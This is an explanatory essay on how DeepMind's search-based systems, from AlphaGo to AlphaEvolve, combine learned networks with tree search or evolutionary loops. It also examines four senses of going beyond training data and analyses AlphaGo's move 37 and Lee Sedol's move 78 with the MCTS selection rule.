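# Novel strategies from search-based AI: AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

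## How these systems join a learned model to a search

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are AI systems that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced between 2016 and 2025. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games, and the other three look for algorithms and mathematical constructions. All five have produced strategies or solutions that no person had found before. Each combines a neural network, which has learned what a promising option looks like, with a search that tries many options and keeps the best.

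The best-known case comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on a point that, according to Google after the match, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, as DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*, but AlphaGo won the game. The program contained a network that had learned to predict human moves, but it also searched ahead and used the results to choose its move.

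### The parts, in one small position

A game with about *b* legal moves per turn that lasts about *d* turns has roughly *b*^*d* possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go. That is more than 10^120 sequences for chess and about 10^360 for Go, too many for any program to search completely. One of AlphaGo's networks narrows the range of moves worth trying, and the other makes it unnecessary to play every line to its end.

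A simple chess position shows how a learned model and a search work together. White has a king near the corner, shut in behind three pawns, and a rook on the same back row. Black has a rook and an undefended pawn in the middle of the board. (In chess notation, White has king g1, rook d1 and pawns a2, f2, g2, h2; Black has king g8, rook e8 and pawns d5, f7, g7, h7.) It is White's turn, and the rook can take the undefended pawn. But that would leave the back row unguarded, and Black's rook could move there and deliver checkmate, because the white king would have no escape. The sensible move is to push the outermost of the three pawns one square, which gives the king a way out and keeps the black pawn under attack.

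A *policy* is a model's set of probabilities for what to do next, computed in one pass without looking ahead. The probability of action *a* in position *s* is written *p*(*a*|*s*). Suppose a half-trained network gives 70% to the capture, 20% to the pawn push and 10% to all other moves together. This policy is reasonable, since taking a free pawn is usually right. When a search starts from these probabilities, each one is called the *prior* of its move, meaning its probability before any search has examined it. A program that picks moves according to the policy's probabilities, without searching, is running on *learned habit*. In this position, it would play the capture and lose the game seven times out of ten.

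A *value* is a model's estimate of how well a position will turn out, here from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Formally, it is the expected final result if both sides follow a given policy from that position, so it depends on the policy. The half-trained network might estimate White's value at +0.3 after the capture, which leaves White a pawn up, and +0.1 after the push.

The *simulator* determines exactly what follows from an action. In a board game, it is just the rules. During its search, AlphaZero uses them to determine the position that results from a sequence of moves, whether the game is over, and who won (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

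*Tree search* examines possible continuations and sends the results back to the choice at hand. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaTensor use a kind known as Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many trial lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line the program picks a move by a rule that favours high priors, good average results so far and few earlier visits. When the line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network supplies a value for it, and the program works that number into the running average of every move along the path. (AlphaGo also played such positions out quickly to the end and mixed the result with the network's estimate.)

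In the chess position, most of the early lines start with the capture because its prior is 70%, and they return a value of +0.3. Then one line goes a step deeper and tries Black's rook move, which is checkmate and counts as −1 for White. The capture's average value falls with each further visit, and the search shifts to the pawn push. After 100 lines, the tally might be 12 visits for the capture, 83 for the push and 5 for everything else. The program plays the move with the most visits, so it chooses the push. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) explains the purpose of search with a similar example, in which the network's first choice wins a pawn but the search finds the dangerous reply.

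The prior still determines which moves the search tries first. A move with a tiny prior may never be tried, which is why the choice of a one-in-ten-thousand move needs explaining. The prior also keeps the search small enough to be practical. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a world-champion program with hand-built rules for judging positions, yet it lost none of their 100 games.

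*Self-play* is training on games that the system plays against itself. A network that keeps taking the pawn in this position will lose, and training on those losses lowers the value it assigns to the capture, without any human examples.

The last part is the *evaluator*, a program that scores or checks a finished candidate. Suppose someone wants not a move but a short program that plays rook endings like this one. The evaluator runs each proposed program on a few hundred positions and returns the share of points the program scored. This score is a measurement of how the complete program performs, regardless of how it works, whereas a value is a learned guess about something unfinished.

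### Three places where search can act

A system can use search when it chooses a move or an answer, during training, or through a process outside the model. What we can credit to the network depends heavily on which of these applies.

The 100 trial lines were an example of search *at the moment of choice*, which doesn't change the network. If the same position comes up tomorrow, the policy will again put 70% on the capture and the search will have to find the checkmate again. AlphaGo worked this way. Its policy network first learned to imitate human players, then improved through self-play in which it picked moves directly from its own probabilities, without tree search. AlphaGo added the search when it played actual games.

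Search *during training* feeds its results back into the network. AlphaZero adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the visit shares (12, 83 and 5 in the example). After enough training, the policy prefers the pawn push and avoids the trap without searching, but it learned this from earlier searches, which ran 800 trial lines for every move of the training games. So an AlphaZero network that plays without search still depends on search in a sense, and this complicates any attempt to weigh the network's contribution against that of search.

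Search *outside the model* treats a language model as one component in a larger program. In this *evolutionary loop*, the program sends the model some earlier attempts, the model writes a new one, an evaluator scores it, and the better attempts go into later requests. The language model need not learn anything while the loop runs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies the method to a problem about grids of zeros and ones, contrasts AlphaEvolve, which makes its discoveries without any training on the target problem, with TTT-Discover, which adjusts the model's weights to the problem it is working on.

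These places can overlap. AlphaTensor searches when it picks a step and also learns from the games it finishes. AlphaEvolve can use its search over programs to find a better search algorithm.

### The five systems

AlphaGo's policy network learned from about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. Its value network learned from games that an improved version of the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

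AlphaZero replaced the separate policy and value networks with one that outputs both. Instead of learning from human games, it started from random play, given only the rules. It was trained separately for each game, and within 24 hours of training it was playing chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level.

AlphaTensor applied this approach to mathematics. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, as a one-player game. Their system found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 using 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method known since 1969.

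FunSearch runs a pretrained language model in a loop with an evaluator and does not use tree search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports drawing on the order of a million samples from the model. One of the resulting programs builds a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set previously known.

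AlphaEvolve extends that loop from a single short function to whole files of code, which Google's Gemini models write. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

| System | What the search ranges over | What the system learns | Training data | What checks the result | Where search acts |
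|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Continuations of a Go position | A policy and a value, in separate networks | Human games, then self-play | The rules of Go, at the end of the game | Choice of move |
| AlphaZero | Continuations in chess, shogi or Go | A policy and a value, in one network | Self-play only, from random play onwards | The rules of the game, at its end | Choice of move; training |
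| AlphaTensor | Sequences of steps that make up a multiplication method | A policy and a value, in one network | Its own games, plus randomly generated puzzles with known solutions | Exact arithmetic: nothing may be left over | Choice of step; training |
| FunSearch | Short functions in Python | Nothing during the run; the language model comes ready-trained | A large body of text and code, mostly by people | An evaluator for each problem | Outside the model |
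| AlphaEvolve | Whole files of code, in any language | Nothing during the run; the language models come ready-trained | A large body of text and code, mostly by people | An evaluator that the user writes, with one or more scores | Outside the model |

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaTensor as a specialist and AlphaEvolve as more of a generalist, and the table supports this. AlphaTensor needed a network designed for one family of problems, whereas AlphaEvolve needs a starting program and an evaluator. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) asks customers to provide both.

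Hassabis describes AlphaEvolve's search over code as a direct continuation of AlphaGo's search over moves. That is a fair description of the general idea, but the mechanisms are quite different. Tree search can get guidance from unfinished sequences of moves because the value network can score any position, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can score a program only if it runs.

The results also differ in how conclusively they can be checked, which affects how much a "new" result is worth. Anyone can work through AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method and check whether it is correct. Go moves cannot be verified this way: AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37, which is good evidence that the move was sound but does not prove that it was the best one available.

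### Two questions

The results of the five systems do not all lie beyond the training data in the same sense. AlphaGo first learned from human games, so a move that people almost never play is at least unusual relative to those games. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so its departures from the *human record* are not departures from its training data. The human record here means the games, methods and results that people had produced before the system ran. With a language model, the answer might already have been in the training text. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reply that a result that beats the best one known on an open problem cannot have been retrieved. That seems right for the finished construction, but it leaves open how much of the reasoning behind it was already familiar.

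The other question is how much the search added to what the model had learned. This is easiest to judge for AlphaGo, because one can compare the prior probability of a move with the program's choice after searching. It is harder for AlphaZero, because what its network learned came partly from earlier searches. FunSearch's language model does not change during a run, so any improvement over the run has to come from the loop, though the model still has to generate every idea that the loop selects. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard their model as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea, which gives the loop most of the credit. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying model improves, so the model deserves some of the credit too.

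## What it can mean to go beyond the training data

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that neural networks extrapolate all the time. A 2025 textbook appears to take the opposite view, that networks do well within the space of their training and poorly outside it. Budd and Scarfe (2026) quote this textbook to support their own argument in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*.

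Both claims can be true, because "extrapolation" means something different in each. Balestriero and colleagues mean that new inputs fall outside a geometric region around the training data. The textbook definition is that performance drops when the inputs become unfamiliar. People also call a result new because it was improbable, or because nobody had produced it before. These are four different tests (geometric, functional, statistical and historical), and a claim that AlphaGo or AlphaEvolve went beyond its data is unclear unless we know which test it uses.

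### The geometric test

Machine learning researchers usually define interpolation and extrapolation using the *convex hull* of the training points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points. The hull of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ contains every sum λ₁*x*₁ + … + λₙ*x*ₙ in which each λ is at least 0 and the λs add up to 1. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and a point outside it counts as extrapolation.

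The hull of three training points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is the triangle with those corners. The point (1, 1) lies inside, because it equals half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) lies outside, because reaching it would require weights of ¾ on (4, 0) and ¾ on (0, 4), which add up to 1.5, more than the allowed total of 1.

Even in two dimensions, this is an odd way to measure novelty. The point (2.1, 2.1) counts as extrapolation although it is barely past the edge of the triangle. If the training points formed a large ring, the centre would count as interpolation although no training example was near it.

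In many dimensions the test breaks down. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For 100 dimensions that is roughly 10^13 points, and for 200 dimensions it is roughly 6 × 10^27. (The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are only a guide.)

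Real images behave the same way. The researchers ran photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, through a trained network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. For the same photographs, the share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Even if photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, that may not reduce the amount of data needed. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data placed along a single curve, so that one number was enough to locate each point. The amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve bent.

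We can write a Go position as 722 numbers, two for each of the 361 points on the board. The first is 1 if a black stone is there and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for white. Each position is then a corner of a 722-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the other corners. An average of zeros and ones can equal 0 only if all of them are 0, and 1 only if all of them are 1, so the only mixture that reproduces a position is that position itself. Every position missing from the training set therefore counts as extrapolation, even if it contains no new idea and differs from a training position only in where one irrelevant stone sits.

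This makes the test nearly useless for telling what is novel from what is routine. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it.

One way to salvage the idea is to measure how far outside the hull a point lies. Yousefzadeh (2021) did this in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. All the test images lay outside the hull, but the farthest was about 3,500 units away, less than the average distance of 4,838 units between two training images. Random points would lie much farther out. The test images therefore required only moderate extrapolation, which fits the common-sense view that they are the same kind of image as the training images. The weakness of this measure, as Yousefzadeh acknowledges, is that the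 distance between two images' pixel values often means little. Changing the background behind a cat moves the image a long way, but it is still a picture of a cat.

The other way is to draw the hull around whole data sets instead of single examples, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) does. Suppose a network learns to recognise coloured digits from two training sets. Colour alone predicts the right answer 80% of the time in one and 90% of the time in the other. Any mixture of the two gives a figure between 80% and 90%, so a test set where the figure is 10% lies well outside the hull. Being outside the hull is informative again because the data can vary in so few directions.

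### The functional test

A network that has learned to rely on colour will do well on any mixture of those two training sets but badly on the set where colour misleads, while one that has learned the shapes of the digits will do well on all three. Under the functional test, a system extrapolates if it still performs well on kinds of cases that its training did not cover, as the second network does.

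*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defines the test mathematically. Let *F* be a set of possible test conditions, and let *R*ₑ(θ) be the average error of a model with parameters θ under condition *e*. The model's score is its worst result, the maximum of *R*ₑ(θ) over all *e* in *F*. No model can do well under every imaginable condition, so choosing *F* means making an assumption about which conditions the model might encounter.

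Most of the disagreement is about that choice. Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation within the training set's scope from extrapolation beyond it, and points out that nobody expects a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. Budd and Scarfe use a scale from the AI researcher François Chollet, in which local generalisation handles expected variation within one task, broad generalisation handles surprises across related tasks, and extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks across wide domains. AlphaZero's skill in chess positions it has never seen is local on this scale. Even local generalisation can have gaps, since superhuman Go programs lose in certain strange positions that people have learned to set up.

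Of the four tests, only the functional one requires the system's output to be good, so it is the most useful to someone who has to rely on the system. It needs many cases, though, because we can't judge from a single move, however good, whether the program would do as well in other positions of the same kind.

### The statistical test

Under the statistical test, an output goes beyond the data if it had a low probability. Google's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 is an example of such a probability.

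The probability can come from the data or from a trained model. Counting cases in the data rarely works, because most Go positions past the opening occur there once or not at all. Researchers therefore use a model's probabilities instead, which introduces the model's own errors. For example, Yousefzadeh notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat. A model's confidence in its answer therefore does not show that the input resembled its training data.

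Improbable outputs are also easy to produce. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, most moves are improbable because they are bad. A long output is improbable as a whole even if every step is ordinary. If a player follows the policy for 150 moves and each chosen move has a probability of one half, that exact sequence has a probability of about 7 × 10^−46.

Budd and Scarfe discuss a 2024 definition of open-endedness that addresses part of this problem. The definition, from a group led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind, sets two requirements for a system's outputs. They must become increasingly unpredictable to an observer whose model of the system stays fixed, and they must become more predictable to an observer who has seen more of them. Random moves fail the second requirement because studying a thousand of them doesn't help the observer predict the next one. A strong new opening passes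 because the observer starts to expect it after enough games. But the result depends on the observer, since a professional and a beginner will find different moves surprising.

### The historical test

Going beyond the training data can mean finding something that is not in the human record. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that people have played Go for more than 2,000 years, and professionally for hundreds, without finding some of the strategies that AlphaGo used.

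In mathematics, the historical test can give a clear answer. If the best published method for a problem needs 49 multiplications, one that needs 47 is new. In Go, the answer depends on what counts as the same move. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, so almost every game between amateurs soon reaches one that has never occurred before. A claim of novelty therefore has to be about an idea rather than a position, and it takes an expert to judge whether two moves in different positions express the same idea.

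The human record also differs from the training data. AlphaGo's human games came from one online server, so an idea missing from them could still appear in an old book. With a language model, the opposite risk is that its training text may already contain a result that looks new to experts.

### One invented move

A hypothetical Go program has learned only from human games. On the twelfth move, while both sides are still dividing up the corners, it places a stone on the exact centre of the board. The four tests might give the following results.

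| Test | The relevant fact (invented) | Beyond the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The resulting position is not in the training set | Yes |
| Statistical | The program's policy gave the move a probability of 1 in 5,000 | Yes |
| Historical | A master played the same idea in a game printed in 1840, which the training set lacks | No |
| Functional | The program wins 60% of its games overall, but 35% of those with an early stone in the centre | No |

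If the program had played a standard corner move to which its policy gave a 30% probability, the geometric answer would still be yes, because that position is also new, but the statistical answer would change to no. If every copy of the 1840 book had burned, the historical answer for the centre move would change to yes, even though the program would be the same.

### Whose data?

The training data are less clear with self-play than in that example, because the system produces its own data as it learns. Hassabis writes that even AlphaGo, which started from human games, went on to play hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

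A program that starts from random play tries the same centre move about once in 350 games, because 350 points are empty on the twelfth move. That is far more often than the human-trained policy's 1 in 5,000, because random play ignores human habits. If the move tends to win, training raises its probability, perhaps to one in three, and by then the program has played it in many games.

The result of the statistical test now depends on which games the move is compared with. The move is rare among human games, a little unusual among the random games at the start of training, and routine among the program's recent games. When people say that a system like AlphaZero went beyond its training data, they usually mean that it went beyond the human record, which it did by practising.

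One could also count only the earliest random games as the training data, in which case nearly all of AlphaZero's skill lies beyond it. This is a little misleading because AlphaZero improved gradually. Each round of training started from games only slightly weaker than the ones it led to, and the rules of the game added new information each time by determining who had won.

### Hassabis's three levels

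According to Budd and Scarfe, Hassabis presented his own scheme at a panel at MIT in 2023, with three levels of creativity: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. His example of interpolation is a system that is given millions of pictures of cats and produces an average-looking cat. He puts AlphaGo at the level of extrapolation, because it found strategies that no human had thought of. Invention would mean coming up with Go itself.

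The lower two levels, interpolation and extrapolation, rest on different tests. Hassabis's interpolation fits the geometric test because an average of examples lies inside their convex hull by definition. His extrapolation doesn't fit that test, because an ordinary new photograph of a cat also falls outside the hull and nobody would rank it with AlphaGo's play. It fits the historical test, with the added condition that the new strategy works. Move 37 was also improbable for a human player, but Hassabis stresses that nobody found such strategies in 2,000 years. He doesn't claim that AlphaGo would cope with kinds of position outside its training, which the functional test would require. He uses the same standard in Albergotti (2026), in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, where he describes true creativity as forming a concept that goes further than extrapolating from what humans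 already know.

Hassabis's standard for invention is that a system create a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". None of the four tests covers this requirement. It is easy to make a game that nobody has played, for example by putting Go on a board with 23 lines a side and banning the first ten moves from the corners, but it is difficult to make a good one. AlphaGo worked within rules that people had supplied, and those rules determined who had won. (Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in computers, similarly distinguished exploring a set of rules from transforming it.) Hassabis suggests that a brief for a new game might include rules that take five minutes to learn, a lifetime or more to master, beauty, and a playing time of three or four hours. A program could measure the playing time through self-play, but it is hard to see how anyone would write an evaluator for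 beauty.

Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss a version for physics that would be easier to grade. Researchers would train a system on what people knew up to 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis's answer for the systems of early 2026 was "clearly no". The cutoff date makes clear whose data the system would have to go beyond, as long as no later text slips into the training set, and physicists already know what a correct answer looks like.

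## How tree search finds or misses an unlikely move: move 37 and move 78

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which a program that only imitated human players would choose about once in 10,000 tries. Lee played a similarly unlikely move, move 78, in the fourth game. AlphaGo's search led it to move 37 but left it unprepared for move 78. Both results depended on where the program got its priors and values, and on the rule it used to weigh them against each other.

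### The networks of 2016

AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. According to Silver and colleagues, it predicted the human move correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015) found in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that an earlier network of this kind ranked the expert's move in its top ten 94% of the time, so a search needs some way to reach the expert's move in the other 6% of positions.

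In the self-play stage, a copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The refined network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same final result, so a network trained on whole human games memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues fixed this by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each, after which the two errors were almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

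The way those games were generated matters for move 37. The human-trained policy played each game up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one move at random from all the legal ones, and the refined policy played both sides to the end. Each training example paired the position just after the random move with the final result. So the value network was trained on millions of positions that came from moves few people would choose, and it learned how such games turned out between strong players.

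AlphaGo used a separate *rollout policy* for its *rollouts*, which were quick playouts to the end of the game. This policy chose moves based on small patterns of stones. It was much less accurate than the policy network but took two microseconds to choose a move instead of three milliseconds. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the result of one rollout and the value network's estimate.

AlphaGo's priors, which guide which moves the search looks at, came from the original human-trained policy. The policy refined through self-play was the stronger player, but Silver and colleagues found that the whole program played better with the original one. They thought this was probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The values, which estimate how good a position is, worked better when they came from the refined policy's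 games.

Removing or replacing any one of its main parts weakened AlphaGo. The single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2890, on a scale where a 230-point gap means the stronger player wins about 79% of games. Its rating was 2416 without the value network, 2177 without rollouts, and 2077 when simple pattern-based probabilities replaced the policy network.

The policy network's speed also mattered. Silver and colleagues tried a larger network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Playing without search, it beat the standard policy network in 69% of games. But it took more than ten times as long per position, which left AlphaGo with less search, and AlphaGo with this network won only 5% of games against the standard version.

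### The selection rule

At each step of a trial line, or *simulation*, the program picks the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move *a* so far. The rest is a bonus for exploration. *P*(*a*) is the prior, *N* is the number of visits to all the moves in that position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*. The constant *c* sets the bonus's weight relative to *Q*(*a*), and AlphaGo used *c* = 5.

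A move's bonus shrinks as its own visits accumulate. An unvisited move's bonus keeps growing with √*N*, so every legal move is eventually tried, though how long that takes depends on its prior.

Suppose there are only two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.9999 and a true value of 0.50, while move B has a prior of 0.0001 and a true value of 0.55. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, these values correspond to winning chances of 75% and 77.5%. For simplicity, assume that every simulation returns the move's true value.

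The program also needs a starting value for a move it has not tried. AlphaGo's records for a new move begin with zero visits and zero total value, which gives an average of zero divided by zero, so something has to fill the gap. One option is to assume that B is worth the same as A, 0.50. Then only the bonuses matter. After *N* simulations, all of them on A, the bonuses are

- for A: 5 × 0.9999 × √*N* / (1 + *N*), which is roughly 5/√*N*
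- for B: 5 × 0.0001 × √*N*, which is 0.0005√*N*

These are equal when *N* is about 10,000, and that is when the program first tries B.

The other option is to assume that an untried move is worth 0, an even game. B's bonus then also has to make up for a deficit of 0.50. The condition becomes 0.0005√*N* = 0.50 + 5/√*N*, which gives about 1.02 million simulations. The choice of starting value therefore delays the discovery of B by a factor of 100.

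Once the program tries B, B's value of 0.55 replaces the assumed value. In the first case, the program then visits B more than 100 times in a row, until A's bonus has grown enough that the program returns to A. After that, visits to A grow only as 100√*N*, and the rest go to B.

| Simulations so far | B's share of visits if an untried move counts as 0.50 | B's share if an untried move counts as 0 |
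|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 29% | 0% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0% |
| 3,000,000 | 94% | 66% |

In the first case, B had the better average from 10,000 simulations onwards, but AlphaGo would choose it only after 40,000, when B took the lead in visits. To guard against this, the match version searched for longer if the most-visited move was not the one with the highest average.

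Raising *c* to 10 would make the pessimistic program try B sooner, after about 270,000 simulations instead of a million. The optimistic program would still first try B at 10,000, but B would take longer to draw level with A, at 160,000 simulations instead of 40,000, because the larger constant also increases the bonus for A.

Silver and colleagues give a speed of about 1,000 rollouts per second for each processor thread, so a machine with 48 processors could manage perhaps 48,000 a second at best. At that speed, 10,000 simulations from the current board position would take a fraction of a second, and a million would take about 20 seconds. AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors, so these times show only the rough size of the effect. Each position several moves deeper in the tree gets only a small fraction of the visits, so an unlikely move is much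 easier to find when it is the program's own next move than when it is the opponent's reply three moves later.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. It played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. The move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

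Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. A Go player recalls this in *What was so great about Move 37?*, an online discussion. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply to move 37.

Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure almost certainly came from the policy network, which was trained on games by strong players on an online server, so it describes those players. A top professional might have been more or less likely to consider the move. The figure was not the probability that AlphaGo would play the move, but the search took its priors from the same network, so the move probably entered the search with a prior of about 1 in 10,000.

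Move 37 needed a high average value to overcome its low prior. Half of that average came from rollouts and half from the value network. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) argues that the high value must have come from the value network, which learned from self-play, because the rollout policy had learned from human games.

The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has a gap. A rollout begins after the unusual move is already on the board, so the rollout policy does not have to approve of the move. It only has to play the rest of the game, and ordinary human-style play from that position might have favoured Black too. Still, there is a good reason to give the value network much of the credit. Its training included positions that followed random moves, and a random choice among 300 legal moves picks any given one far more often than once in 10,000. (This assumes that DeepMind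 trained the match version in a similar way. It was three to four stones stronger than the version that Silver and colleagues describe.)

The search tried the move despite its low prior, followed the likely replies, and averaged the values of the resulting positions. The value network alone could have scored each legal move once, but a single score can be badly wrong, and picking the highest of 250 scores tends to select a move whose score is too high. Averaging over many continuations makes such an error less likely to decide the move.

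Silver and colleagues published the kind of figures needed to judge more exactly how much learning and search each contributed to move 37, but for a position from an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. For each candidate move, they show the probability from the policy network trained on human games, the value network's estimate before search, the separate averages after search from the value network and from rollouts, and the share of visits. If the value network ranked move 37 first before any search, the choice would be mostly due to what the network had learned in self-play, whereas a move that rose only after thousands of simulations would owe more to search.

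### What stronger programs make of it

KataGo is an open-source Go program that is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. In a 2026 match, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone handicap. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes this handicap as roughly one extra move at the start.

In the online discussion of move 37, KataGo's main developer wrote that a recent version of KataGo's policy network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times Google's figure, and a search using that prior would try the move within its first few simulations. The developer concludes that the move is intuitive for the network and does not depend on deep search. There are no critical tactics to work out, and the difficulty is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves.

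This shows that a network can learn to favour the move, but not that AlphaGo's policy favoured it in 2016. KataGo's policy, like that of AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, learns from self-play games in which the program searches. The policy that guided AlphaGo's search learned from human games and gave the move a low probability, so AlphaGo had to find it through search.

KataGo also casts doubt on how important the move was. Hassabis wrote in 2026 that it proved decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But KataGo's developer says the evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, and that both players had other, about equally good options.

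AlphaGo's flat evaluation is weak evidence of how much move 37 mattered, because a strong program's estimate is already based on good play by both sides. Even a brilliant move leaves the estimate unchanged if the program expected it. The equally good alternatives are better evidence. If AlphaGo could have played elsewhere with the same chances, its win did not depend on finding move 37, though the stone may well have helped it win later, as Hassabis describes. Move 37 was a good move that people had learned not to consider, but it is usually credited with more than that.

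### Move 78

In the fourth game, on 13 March, AlphaGo played Black again and was ahead when Lee played move 78, a wedge between two black stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes Redmond calling Lee's move "really brilliant". It became known as "God's Touch", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Google put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

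The low prior worked against AlphaGo here because its search used the same human-trained policy to predict Lee's replies when choosing its earlier moves. The search first tries a reply with a prior of 0.0001 only after about 10,000 visits to the position before it, even on the optimistic assumption about untried moves. AlphaGo could therefore allow the wedge after examining it very little.

AlphaGo also had almost no earlier analysis to build on after the wedge. It normally keeps the part of the tree below the move its opponent plays, so it has a lot of analysis to reuse when that move is one it expected. A Go player suggested this explanation in a forum thread that day, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. A human player would probably have stopped to think after such a move, but a chart of the thinking times posted by another player showed that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so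 to reply.

But the low prior cannot be the whole explanation. When AlphaGo chose move 79, it no longer had to predict the wedge, which was already on the board. Hassabis tweeted during the game that the mistake was on move 79, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). The forum thread quotes the rest of the tweet, which says that AlphaGo's assessment reflected the mistake only around move 87. For about eight moves, then, the program was searching positions that followed the wedge and still rating them as good for Black.

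That points to an error in the values, and the worked example shows why such an error is worse than a low prior. Suppose the network wrongly rates the better move B at 0.45 instead of 0.55. The program still tries B after 10,000 simulations, but it gets a low value and doesn't try B a second time until about 75,000 simulations, or a third until about 144,000. A low prior alone delays the discovery of a good move only until the program tries it and gets a high value. If the value is also wrong, the trial appears to confirm the low prior.

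The developers' own explanations fit this. Aja Huang, who helped build AlphaGo and placed its stones during the match, discussed the loss in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. His slides listed two possible causes, each with a question mark, according to notes in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. One was a *horizon effect*, meaning the correct answer lay too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness in the value network, which had seen too few similar positions in training. Huang said the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The note-taker thought this came mostly from more training.

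Silver described the failure as a "delusion", a gap in the program's knowledge that could last for tens of moves. Before the match, the team had seen delusions in about one game in five, so Silver had predicted a 4–1 result. He traced them to both the human data and the search, and thought the remedy was to let the system play on, lose, and correct its estimates through further self-play.

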